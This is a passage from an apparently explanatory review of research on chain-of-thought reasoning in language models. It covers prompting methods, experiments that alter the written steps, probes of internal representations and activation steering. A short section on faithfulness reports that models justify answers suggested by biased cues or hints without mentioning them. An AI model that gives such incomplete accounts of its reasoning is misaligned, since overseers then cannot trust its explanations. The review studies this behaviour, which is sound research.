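The model minimizes its average training loss by predicting expansion with 80% probability each time, whichever condition follows. If the texts follow the order $C_1, C_2, A$, the model can learn the correct answers, 100% and 0%. Liu and colleagues call the habit of concluding from $C_1$ alone "biased reasoning". A model with this habit would give expansion an 80% chance even in a rigid container if it drew its conclusion straight after mentioning the heat.

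The argument shows less than its name suggests. For a reader who has seen only the first premise, 80% is the correct estimate. It becomes an error if the model keeps it after reading both premises, but the proof does not imply that it would. A model that has seen both orders in training can learn to estimate 80% at one position in a sentence and 100% or 0% at the other. The more plausible danger is that the model, in its own writing, commits to a conclusion before it has gone through all the premises. A prompt that makes it list the premises first would help.

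### What a misread premise costs

Liu and colleagues also consider a question that contains both premises, one of which is easy to miss. "Bob comes into the room" implies that a man comes in, but the emphasis is on the name. Let $u$ be the probability that the model reads both premises correctly. Let $P$ be the true distribution over answers given the premises, and $Q$ the model's prediction when it misreads something. Liu and colleagues assume that the model knows exactly how the answer depends on the premises, so that it predicts $P$ whenever it has read them correctly. Its overall prediction $M$ is then a mixture:

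$$M = uP+(1-u)Q$$

(The paper's notation for $Q$ covers only the case in which both premises are misread. For the two cases to add up, $Q$ has to include misreading just one.)

Subtracting the mixture $M$ from the truth $P$ gives $P-M=(1-u)(P-Q)$. If $V$ is the sum over all answers of the absolute difference between $P$ and $Q$, the same sum for $P$ and $M$ is $(1-u)V$.

The usual measure of how far a prediction is from the truth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match:

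$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that this divergence is at least half the square of the summed absolute difference. Putting in $(1-u)V$ gives the bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)\;\ge\;\frac{(1-u)^2V^2}{2}$$

For a question with two possible answers, the correct reading might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a misreading 0.2 and 0.8. If the model reads correctly with probability $u = 0.7$, then $V = 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4$, and the bound is $0.09 \times 1.96 / 2 \approx 0.088$. The model predicts 0.69 and 0.31, which diverges from the truth by about 0.126, somewhat above the bound.

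In this example, the model still favours the right answer and would favour the wrong one only if $u$ fell below 3/7, or about 0.43. Misreading can therefore increase the divergence without changing the answer, so counting correct answers measures the quantity in the theorem only roughly.

The theorem also differs from the argument about word order because it assumes perfect knowledge. A model that had learned to draw its conclusion from $C_1$ alone would not have perfect knowledge. The bound concerns a model that doesn't have this bias but sometimes misreads the question.

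### A test with pronouns

Liu and colleagues couldn't measure $u$ directly, so they varied how hard a text was to understand and recorded the model's accuracy. They used sentences from WinoBias, a dataset built to detect gender stereotypes about 40 occupations. In "The manager promoted the housekeeper because she appreciated the dedication", the model has to work out who "she" is. "She" is the manager, because the manager's appreciation would explain the promotion.

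One kind of added sentence was meant to make the original easier by ruling out the wrong character, such as a remark that the housekeeper ate fruit because *he* likes it. A weaker hint showed only that the right character was possible, such as a remark that the manager ate fruit because *she* likes it. Similar but unhelpful sentences about people eating fruit were meant to make the surrounding text more confusing.

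They then tested two instructions added to "Let's think step by step". "Echo" was an instruction to observe and echo all the relevant information, which should help when there is distracting text. "Expand" was an instruction to observe and expand the information, which should help when the sentence itself is hard to interpret. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with step-by-step prompting alone and, in brackets, the change in percentage points with Echo and with Expand.

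| | No distracting sentences | Two | More than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint rules out the wrong character | 76.3% (+11.4, +7.8) | 55.8% (+6.1, +3.0) | 54.0% (+7.1, +2.3) |
| Hint allows the right character | 69.2% (+3.5, +6.3) | 65.2% (+6.3, +7.8) | 59.3% (+8.6, +4.6) |
| No hint | 66.7% (−0.8, +3.8) | 50.8% (−1.3, +5.8) | 48.5% (+3.0, +5.8) |

Accuracy fell from 76.3% in the easiest condition to 48.5% in the hardest, about what guessing between the two characters would give. The percentages are consistent with a set of 396 questions, which would put the standard error at a little over two points, so chance can't explain the drop. Distracting sentences lowered accuracy in every row.

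The effect of the hints is less regular. When there were distractions, the model did worse with the hint that ruled out the wrong character than with the weaker hint, by 9 points and 5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that helpful sentences lose some of their effect when mixed with unhelpful ones, which seems likely because all the sentences are about people eating fruit. But accuracy did not simply fall as the sentence became harder, as they had predicted it would.

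As expected, Echo did better than Expand in the three cells above the diagonal, where distraction was the larger problem, and Expand did better in the three below it. But Echo's largest gain, 11.4 points, came in the condition with no distracting sentences, where it should have helped least.

Longer answers do not explain the gains. Echo produced shorter answers than step-by-step prompting alone, and across the nine conditions neither prompt's gain was related to the number of extra tokens. Few of the experiments on structured prompts have ruled out this explanation. Even Expand recovered only about 6 of the 28 points between the hardest and easiest conditions.

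### The combined prompt on other tests

The full method, which Liu and colleagues call Language-of-Thoughts, combines both instructions. One version tells the model to "observe, expand, and echo all the relevant information based on the question", usually alongside step-by-step prompting. These are some of its largest gains and some of the cases where it made no difference or did harm:

| Test | Model | Chain of thought | Combined prompt |
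|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, questions about age | GPT-4o-mini | 58.5% | 76.9% |
| BBQ, questions about nationality | Qwen2 72B | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Alice problem | Qwen2 72B | 9.0% | 40.5% |
| Alice problem | Llama 3.1 70B | 18.0% | 11.5% |
| Alice problem | DeepSeek-V3 | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | Llama 3.1 70B | 23.2% | 42.2% |
| LSAT, law-school admission test | GPT-4o-mini | 31.7% | 31.7% |
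| LSAT | Mistral 7B | 21.3% | 18.5% |
| MuSiQue, questions that combine several facts | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 64.5% |
| Abductive reasoning | Mistral 7B | 32.1% | 29.2% |

BBQ is a test of social stereotypes. In one item, an old man talks to a much younger man in the park, and the question is who has trouble remembering things. The text gives no answer, so the correct choice is that one can't tell. With step-by-step prompting, DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote that older people tend to have more memory problems and picked the old man. With the combined prompt, it first listed what the text contained, noted that memory wasn't mentioned, and picked neither man.

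This was one of the method's best results, but much of the gain wasn't specific to it. On the questions about age, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.5% with least-to-most prompting, 75.7% with rephrasing followed by steps, and 81.1% with Echo alone. Echo alone also beat the version of the combined prompt in the table on all twelve combinations of model and stereotype, so the instruction to expand seems to have lowered scores somewhat on BBQ.

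The Alice problem states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The usual mistake is to leave out Alice herself. Expand alone raised Qwen2's score to 66.5%, but on Llama every version of the method did worse than a plain chain of thought. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest model tested, did well with little or no help from the method.

On eight general benchmarks with up to six models each, the combined prompt beat chain of thought in 37 of 46 cases, tied in one and lost in eight. The average gain was 12 points on GPQA and 2 points on the other seven. The GPQA gain is suspect because the chain-of-thought scores ranged from 19.9% to 25.2%, and guessing among the four options would score 25%. Liu and colleagues reused these baseline responses from an earlier study, and the prompt seems unlikely to be the only reason for such a large difference. Two points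 is a more realistic estimate of what the prompt adds. Answering directly sometimes worked better than either method. On deductive reasoning, for example, Mistral 7B scored 51.3% without any steps and 46.0% with the combined prompt.

On GSM8K, the gain was below one point for five of the six models and 2.2 points for Mistral. These results would fit the theory, because school word problems usually state their premises openly, but several models already scored above 93% and had little room to improve. On a harder version of the dataset, which left more room, the prompt helped three models and slightly hurt the other three.

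Liu and colleagues suspect that small models failed to follow the instructions, and that expanding on a text can sometimes make its biases worse.

### Reading or thinking

The theorem and the experiments are mostly about reading comprehension. The theorem assumes that the model reasons perfectly from whatever it has understood, so every error comes from misunderstanding a premise. Nothing in the proof is specific to language models or their training. It applies equally to a student who overlooks a word in an exam question, even though that student presumably has a language of thought.

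The experiment also doesn't quite test the theory. An implicit expression should convey the same information as an explicit one, but less noticeably. Liu and colleagues instead made the pronoun sentences easier by adding new information. If the housekeeper is a "he", the model can answer by elimination, without using the link between promotion and dedication. A closer test would keep the information fixed and change only the wording, for example by replacing "she appreciated the dedication" with "she was grateful for how hard the housekeeper worked".

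The line between reading and reasoning is also hard to draw. Working out that Alice is one of her brother's sisters could count as noticing an implicit premise or as drawing an inference. If every such inference counts as reading, the theory becomes almost impossible to refute, because any wrong answer can be attributed to a misread premise.

*Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022) describes the classical view of thinking as the manipulation of structured symbols, with language as a mapping between those symbols and outward expression. Liu and colleagues assume this division and build it into their hidden variables, which they never observe. Their results are good evidence that wording and distracting text affect a model's answers, and fair evidence that asking the model to restate the relevant information helps a little. They don't show that a model reasoning from well-understood premises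 has anything like a sequence of thoughts behind its words.

### Steps between facts learned apart

Some questions are hard even when they can't be misread. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but probably doesn't describe the city's climate, which is on the page about Paris. A model trained on such pages has rarely seen "France" together with "oceanic climate". If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two connections it has seen often, between France and Paris and between Paris and its climate.

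This offers a reason why steps can help although they bring in no new information about the world. Training texts, like human experience, are local. They tend to put together things that are closely related, and reasoning links the pieces. If $B$ carries all the influence of $A$ on $C$, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

and a learner who knows both factors on the right can work out the left side without ever having seen $A$ and $C$ together.

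Prystawski and colleagues prove that, in a simple chain of variables, estimating the probability of one variable given another is less biased when the estimate goes through the variables between them. They consider an ideal learner that sees only neighbouring pairs and is pulled towards equal probabilities wherever it lacks data. For two distant variables with two possible values each, its direct estimate is always 0.5, while its estimate through the chain is a weighted average of the true probability and 0.5. If the true probability is 0.9 and its weight is 0.6, the estimate through the chain is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$, which is off by 0.16, compared with 0.4 for the direct estimate.

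They then trained small language models from scratch on artificial worlds, each a random network of 100 binary variables that influenced one another. Each training sample listed a few variables from one neighbourhood of the network. Certain pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together, and the models later had to estimate one from the other.

The models did significantly better on these pairs when they first generated the intermediate variables. They did about as well when they chose those variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help, so the gain did not come from extra tokens alone. For pairs that had appeared together in training, the direct estimates were already almost perfect.

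Two further conditions tested whether locality was the reason. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, generating steps brought no substantial benefit. When the samples grouped variables that had little to do with one another, the models never learned reliable connections that they could chain together, so they predicted the overall rate at which the target variable was 1. As with the 80% in the heated gas example, the model predicts an average because it lacks the connection it needs to do better.

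Local training also required less data. A model trained on neighbourhoods and allowed to generate intermediate steps came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on nearly complete samples, including the critical pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well when answering directly.

The result for these small worlds is convincing because the researchers controlled everything the models had seen. Nobody has that control over a large language model, whose training texts also include worked solutions and arguments that span many topics. Prystawski and colleagues consider their findings most relevant to prompts without worked examples, and they do not cover abstract principles. Their account fits the mixed results of step-by-step prompting on everyday knowledge, because steps add little if a model has often seen the relevant facts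 together. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not the four-point loss that Kojima and colleagues saw on CommonsenseQA.

It also leads to different advice from that of Liu and colleagues. Restating the question about France more fully wouldn't help much, because the question doesn't contain the missing link, Paris. The model has to recall something that connects the facts it was given to the answer.

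### The search that written solutions leave out

Some problems are hard because the solver has to find an approach, and neither better reading nor a connecting fact would be enough to solve them. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) argues that training texts contain very little of the thinking that such problems require. A textbook method for high-school algebra describes how to find the solution, so a model can learn the method by imitating the text, but a published proof of a hard theorem usually contains only the successful argument.

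Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. There is a finite set of points, no three on a line. A line turns clockwise around one of the points, the pivot, until it touches another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The task is to show that some choice of starting point and line makes every point the pivot infinitely often.

The solution takes only a few sentences and no advanced mathematics. It starts with a line that has about half of the points on each side. The line keeps this balance whenever it changes pivot. Any other point also has a line through it that divides the set the same way. When the turning line becomes parallel to that one, the two must coincide, so the turning line passes through the point.

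Yet only a handful of the more than 600 participants solved it. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried standard tools from geometry or graph theory without success, and those who succeeded had experimented with many configurations. Someone reading the proof from the beginning can't see why it starts by dividing the points in half, because the writer must have known the whole argument before writing the first line.

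Xiang and colleagues represent this as

$$q\rightarrow z_1\rightarrow\dots\rightarrow z_K\rightarrow(s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where $q$ is the question, $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the written steps and $a$ is the answer. The $z$'s are the thoughts that led to the solution, including failed attempts. They call this hidden part the Meta Chain-of-Thought. In the terms of the causal view, the sequence of thoughts is the series of $z$'s, and the written steps are its product. A model that learns to produce the $s$'s directly from $q$ can write something that looks like a proof without having gone through anything like the process that produces proofs.

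Structured prompts have this problem too. Kramer and Baumann's list goes straight from the goal to the integrated answer, as a finished solution does. Of the prompts that Ebouky and colleagues ran as separate calls, "backtracking" comes closest to covering what a finished solution leaves out, because it deals with failed attempts.

Some of the evidence that search matters is indirect. Xiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on written solutions to mathematics problems. The model's most likely answer was correct about 40% of the time on a standard test. When it made 64 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for nearly 85% of the problems. The model could therefore solve many problems that it didn't reliably solve on the first try. The 85% figure depends on an answer key to pick out the correct attempts, but taking the most frequent answer, which requires no key, also improved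 the score.

Xiang and colleagues also see results on a collection of competition problems as a sign that OpenAI's o1 models had learned to carry out a search within their own text. Most models of 2024 wrote solutions about as long as human solutions, whatever the difficulty. The o1 models did so only on the easiest problems. On harder ones they wrote far more, and their lead over most of the other models grew.

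However, length is weak evidence of search. Xiang and colleagues themselves found that advanced reasoning models often repeat steps with the same meaning, which lengthens the text without adding to the search.

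## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

In many experiments, researchers edit a model's written steps and check whether the answer changes to match. The results are hard to interpret because models sometimes detect a planted error and sometimes copy a number without reasoning from it.

### Altered steps and wrong hints

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, treat a model's work as three variables: the instruction $Z$, the written steps $X$ and the answer $Y$. They change either the instruction or the steps, hold the other fixed, and see what happens to the answer. In maths problems, they change the steps by replacing the numbers in the model's solution with random ones, then have the model answer from the altered text. In logic problems, they negate the last third of the assertions. To change the instruction, they add a hint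 in favour of a wrong answer.

If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect of changing the steps is the change in average accuracy:

$$\text{effect}=E[Y\mid do(X)]-E[Y]$$

The symbol $do(X)$ means that the experimenter sets the steps, whatever the model would have written. Accuracy can fall further from 90% than from 30%, so *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which extended the method to reasoning models, divides the fall by the largest possible fall. On products of three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-4 scored 85.8% when answering from its own steps and 4.0% when answering from altered ones. The relative effect is $(85.8-4.0)/85.8$, or 95.3%.

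Both papers count a variable as a cause of the answer if changing it makes a statistically significant difference. Two yes-or-no results give four possible structures:

| Structure | Do altered steps change accuracy? | Does a wrong hint change accuracy? | Interpretation in the two papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | The model reasons from its steps |
| Common cause | No | Yes | The steps explain an answer the model already favours |
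| Full connection | Yes | Yes | A mixture of reasoning and explaining |
| Isolation | No | No | The question alone determines the answer, as if from memory |

### Worse than no steps at all

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. The figures without steps come from a separate test in which the model had to answer immediately. The last column gives the structure that Fu and colleagues assigned.

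| Task | No steps | Own steps | Altered steps | Wrong hint | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 82.6 | Common cause |
| Multiplication | 48.8 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 84.8 | Causal chain |
| GSM8K | 49.6 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 | Isolation |
| ProofWriter (deduction) | 55.2 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 70.3 | Causal chain |
| FOLIO (deduction) | 70.1 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 67.1 | Isolation |
| LogiQA (exam questions) | 70.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 67.5 | Isolation |

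Multiplication is the clearest case in which the answer depends on the written steps. Writing steps raised accuracy by 33 points, and GPT-4 was far less accurate with altered steps than with none. It evidently followed the wrong numbers, although it could have got almost half of the products right by ignoring them.

GPT-4 rarely needed the written steps to reach its answer. In 74% of its solutions, it wrote incorrect steps but still gave the correct sum.

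On GSM8K, altering the steps lowered GPT-4's score by only 1.4 points, so the third and fourth columns look similar to those for addition. Fu and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of memorised answers. But a model that had memorised the answers could give them without any steps, and GPT-4 solved only 49.6% of the problems that way, so writing clearly helped. When given a solution full of random numbers, it probably went back to the numbers in the question, perhaps keeping the plan of the solution and redoing the arithmetic. A student given a worked solution with obvious misprints would do the same, even if they normally needed to write out the steps.

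The experiment's design gives some support to this reading. Bao and colleagues also tried swapping the names in a solution or shuffling its steps, but dropped these alterations because the model typically started a new line of reasoning. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, did follow the random numbers on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%. So on this test, a model that gets better at catching errors appears to have stopped depending on its steps.

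### How firm the four labels are

The two papers classify GPT-4 on GSM8K differently. Bao and colleagues also gave the model correct steps from the dataset, which raised its score from 94.8% to 100%. They counted this as an effect of the steps and called the structure a causal chain. Fu and colleagues left this test out, so they classified the structure as isolation. They also changed the label for ProofWriter from full connection to causal chain. Giving a model correct steps is a doubtful test, because the model can copy the result from a finished solution without following the argument.

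The labels also depend on the number of problems, so the sizes of the effects are more informative. For GPT-4 on FOLIO, with 204 problems, a relative effect of 7.1% was not significant, so the steps counted as having no influence. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on LogiQA, with 600 problems, an effect of 8.3% was significant, so the task was labelled a causal chain.

DeepSeek-R1 writes a long "thinking" passage and then a shorter solution before giving its answer. Randomising the solution lowered the model's accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8% on addition and from 99.0% to 65.2% on multiplication. Randomising the thinking never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The thinking may still have been useful, because the model wrote the solution after it, and the solution stayed fixed during that test. The test therefore can't detect any influence that the thinking had on the answer through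 the solution.

The test with the wrong hint has the same limitation, because it uses steps the model wrote before the hint appeared. If the hint comes first and the model then writes an argument for the wrong answer, the hint affects the answer through the steps, and this test can't detect that. A chain of thought can therefore affect the answer without being faithful, that is, without reporting what determined the answer.

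### What training does to the dependence

Fu and colleagues compared models trained in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, both trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, each formed a causal chain on five of six tasks. Three smaller models trained by distillation, which means imitating solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, did so on three of six, as did an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The distilled model built on the same base as that Qwen model was more accurate (84% against 76%) but did not form causal chains on more tasks.

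They then ran the reinforcement learning themselves, on a small instruction-tuned Qwen model. The number of causal chains rose from one to four out of six, and they conclude that this kind of training strengthens the causal structure. But the average relative effect of altered steps fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The model gained causal chains because wrong hints stopped having a significant effect on three of the tasks. Resisting wrong hints is useful, but the model didn't rely on its steps more than before.

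The result was closer to their conclusion when training started from a base model without instruction tuning. Averaged over the six tasks, the effect of the steps rose from about 41% to 65%, and the effect of the hint fell from 56% to 15%. Much of the rise came from addition, where the effect of the steps was 5% before training and 98% after it.

The evidence that instruction tuning makes answers depend less on the written steps comes from the Mistral 7B family. The average effect of altering the steps was 39.9% for the base model, 32.4% after training on instructions and 30.1% after further training on human preferences. The models' average accuracy was only about 30%, which makes relative effects unstable. For example, the base model solved one of 500 addition problems and got it wrong when the researchers added the hint, which counted as a 100% effect in the average.

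Prompts can also affect how much the answer depends on the written steps. With two worked examples in the prompt, the effect of the steps on GPT-3.5's answers rose from 40.3% to 50.0%, and the effect of the hint fell from 16.2% to 9.2%. More examples did not increase the effect of the steps further. This is one of the few measurements of whether a prompt changes dependence rather than accuracy, though the prompts contained ordinary examples and no named operations.

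Papers also use "causal effect" in a different sense. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) writes the effect of one step on the next in the same $do$ notation, then has a language model rate the step's impact on a scale up to 100. Such ratings assess the argument and may be a good way to find bad steps, but they can't show whether the model that wrote the steps used them to reach its answer.

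### Easy and hard problems

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a solution that had led to a correct answer, cut off everything after it and made the model continue from there. Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. It followed the planted errors more often on tests where its ordinary accuracy was lower (86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, respectively).

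They mainly conclude that the written steps have little effect on the answer to easy problems but do affect the answer to hard ones. The trend also appears within MMLU, where every subject has the same format. Errors in the steps led to wrong answers in 7.5% of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7% for obscure global facts. They attribute almost all of the variation to the difficulty of the task and very little to the type of error. This is hard to reconcile with their own results on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, where verbal errors such as a confident wrong assertion led to wrong answers in less than a quarter of cases, while altered numbers did so in 64.5%.

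"Decorative" is also too strong for the GSM8K result. Gemma nearly always recovered from a wrong number in its steps, but it still had the question and its earlier steps, and it could write new ones, so it may still have depended on the written steps. It is hard to tell whether Gemma detected the error or continued without detecting it. Among the continuations that didn't end in a wrong answer, the share judged to be silent recoveries ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the judge model.

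Jia and Mu also tested a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters, and errors spread less in it. They credit reinforcement learning, but this model was only trained to imitate the output of a model that had gone through reinforcement learning. Whatever the cause, a model that checks its steps looks less dependent on them in this test, although checking is part of what people mean by careful reasoning.

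### The last line

Many solutions in datasets end with a sentence like "The answer is 24." Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, suspected that experiments with altered steps mostly detect changes to that sentence. Errors in the last third of GSM8K solutions lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the answer sentence, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by 4 points.

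In a more direct test, models received correct reasoning with a wrong answer on the last line. Models with about 7 billion parameters scored zero or close to it because they repeated that answer. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it in 30% of cases, and a Qwen model with 32 billion did so in about 1%.

This finding weakens many results from small models, and perhaps some of Bao and colleagues' results. They altered only the end of each logic solution, because negating assertions at the beginning or in the middle had made little difference. The problem is smaller for GPT-4 on multiplication, because random digits in the partial products lead to a wrong total even if the last line is unchanged, and a larger model would be less inclined to copy that line.

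Garcia also distinguishes reading a solution from writing one. A model that repeats the last line of a finished solution may still work through the steps when it writes its own. In probes during generation, the final answer was fixed early in fewer than 5% of cases. Garcia recommends that researchers first check how well a model does from the question alone. If it does just as well without the steps, researchers can learn little about their role by altering them.

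### Steps that repeat each other

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) separates the computation behind a step from the sentence that expresses it, which is the distinction all these experiments are meant to test. The computation may shape the reasoning that follows and, through it, the answer. Or the model may write the same sentence when what it had before that step already determines the answer. Because the text can be identical in both cases, only an intervention can tell them apart. The paper measures how much the intervention changes the model's confidence in its answer.

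Changing one step can still fail to reveal that an answer depends on the written steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing or changing a single step of a reasoning model's chain made no meaningful difference in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since long chains state important results several times and the model can recover a missing one from elsewhere. For example, if a chain states the shortage of 42 rolls in three places, the model can still use the other two after one is deleted.

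Some of the redundant steps come after the model has settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each possible answer after every step. The models typically went through several short-lived guesses and then switched, often within a single step, to a stable, high-confidence answer. Later steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping the models at the switch shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. A long chain can therefore contain some steps that decide the answer and many later ones that don't affect it, so an average over all the steps describes neither kind well.

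### Content or just more tokens

Rows of dots didn't help the prompted models that Wei and colleagues tested, but models trained to use meaningless tokens can do better. Bao and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. In one, Pfau and colleagues' models solved algorithmic tasks with filler tokens in place of the reasoning steps. In the other, Jin and colleagues improved accuracy by lengthening the steps without adding information.

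In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues went further by training models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using examples that put a record of a search algorithm's steps before each solution. Models trained with records from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained with the correct ones, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct records often wrote an invalid search before a valid path.

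So readable steps can raise accuracy even if their meaning doesn't contribute in the way a reader would assume. But these models had learned from thousands of examples how to use the tokens, and a prompted model gets no such training. Length can't explain GPT-4's collapse on multiplication, because the altered solutions were about as long as the originals. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help in the small artificial worlds of Prystawski and colleagues either.

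### Reasons that go unmentioned

Researchers also test faithfulness by planting a cue and checking whether the model mentions using it. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models would justify an answer suggested by a bias in the prompt without mentioning the bias. According to Jia and Mu, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

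These results are consistent with the finding that such models depend on their steps. A chain of thought can determine the answer without showing why the model wrote those particular steps. With a structured prompt, a model could write a sensible paragraph under the heading "pattern recognition" and use it to reach an answer, even though it wrote the paragraph to fit an answer suggested elsewhere in the prompt.

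### Reading an operation inside the network

All the tests so far look only at the model's inputs and outputs. As a model processes a token, each layer of the network represents it as a long list of numbers. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined whether these numbers show which operation the model is carrying out. They used eight operations, including extracting information, decomposition, recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic, and grouped them under Polya's four stages. They had GPT-5 label passages in correct solutions by two Qwen models and Gemma 4.

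For each operation $c$, they computed the average representation $\mu_c$ of its passages and the average $\mu_{\neg c}$ of all the others, after a projection that sharpens the differences between operations. The direction from one average to the other is

$$d_c=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_{\neg c}}{\lVert \mu_c-\mu_{\neg c}\rVert}$$

and the score of a new passage with representation $z$ is the product $z^\top d_c$, which is high if the passage lies in that direction. They then measured how often a passage of the right kind scores higher than one of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Qwen3-8B the average was 0.937, and the separation was clearest in the middle layers.

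The representations contain more information than a passage's vocabulary or its position in the solution, though vocabulary alone accounts for most of the score. Words can indicate the operation, since arithmetic passages contain digits and final answers contain "therefore". A classifier using only the words scored 0.849, and one using only position scored 0.718. On passages with words typical of a different operation, the classifier using the representations still scored 0.919. The same token also had different representations in different operations, mainly in the middle and later layers.

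In one intervention, Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a passage from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, and that token's score for the right operation fell. The preceding reasoning therefore helps produce the representation. The experiment doesn't show that the representation affects what the model writes or answers, and Jeong and colleagues describe their analysis as mainly diagnostic.

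The labels are approximate too. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages. The operation was almost as easy to detect in passages with factual errors (0.955) as in comparable passages without them (0.971). A model can represent a passage as deduction while deducing wrongly, so detecting the operation in the network is weak evidence that the model performed it well.

### Switching parts off

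To show that a model uses something, researchers have to change it. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. They divided 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, assigned each smaller question to one of eight cognitive functions and identified the heads whose activity best predicted the function. They then suppressed the output of these heads and, for comparison, the output of the same number of randomly chosen heads.

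In most cases, suppressing the selected heads had a far larger effect than suppressing random ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave essentially the same answer as before to 54.7% of the logical reasoning questions when random heads were suppressed, but to only 4.7% when the "logic" heads were. Calculation in Llama 3.2 3B was an exception, since suppressing random heads damaged it more than suppressing the "maths" heads.

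A head may belong to more than one function. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed the same on two functions, retrieval (finding information in the text) and recall (drawing on stored knowledge).

| Model | Heads suppressed | Retrieval | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 |
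| | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen, suppressing each group of heads mainly affected that group's own function. In Llama, suppressing the retrieval heads disturbed recall at least as much as suppressing the recall heads did, so the retrieval heads seem to do something both functions need. The measure is crude, because it compares the wording and meaning of the answers before and after suppression. Ma and colleagues have good evidence that the heads contribute to the output, but weaker evidence that the eight psychological names describe what the heads do.

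### Steering

A gentler intervention pushes the network's activity in a chosen direction while the model reasons. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, divided reasoning steps into linear ones and non-linear ones, such as checking or backtracking. They recognised the second kind by words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". For the heads that best distinguished the two, they averaged the activity $v$ over the non-linear steps and subtracted a multiple of it from the current activity $x$:

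$$\hat{x}=x-\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ suppresses non-linear steps and a negative one encourages them. In one example, a distilled DeepSeek model took 17 steps without steering, 12 with suppression and 45 with encouragement, and got the right answer each time. Steering the heads that least distinguished linear from non-linear steps hardly changed the number of steps. This is evidence that the activity influences the model's written reasoning.

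The full method, called CREST, suppresses the non-linear direction throughout. With the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, it shortened answers to competition problems from 2022 to 2024 by 31%, while accuracy stayed at 44%. Much of the checking and backtracking had apparently made no difference to the result. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on another competition rose from 72.5% to 90%, the largest gain reported. These scores are consistent with a set of 40 problems, which would make the gain seven problems. For the same model on AIME 2025, the paper reports a gain of 10 points in one place and 3.3 in another.

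Zhang and colleagues describe the heads they found as a small subset, but steering worked best with about 38% of all heads. A direction found with words like "Wait" may also contain much that is unrelated to checking. They acknowledge this by filtering the direction for noise.

Jia and Mu could predict fairly well from Gemma's internal activity whether it would ignore a planted error, correct it or follow it, but they had much less success changing that behaviour. Pushing the activity along the direction they used for prediction had no effect on the behaviour in more than 11,000 attempts. When they pushed along eight directions at once, at the highest strength, the behaviour changed in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. The predictions appeared to be 99.9% accurate when keywords were used to label the behaviour, but accuracy fell to 75% when a language model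 judged it instead.

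## How prompted reasoning compares with human reasoning

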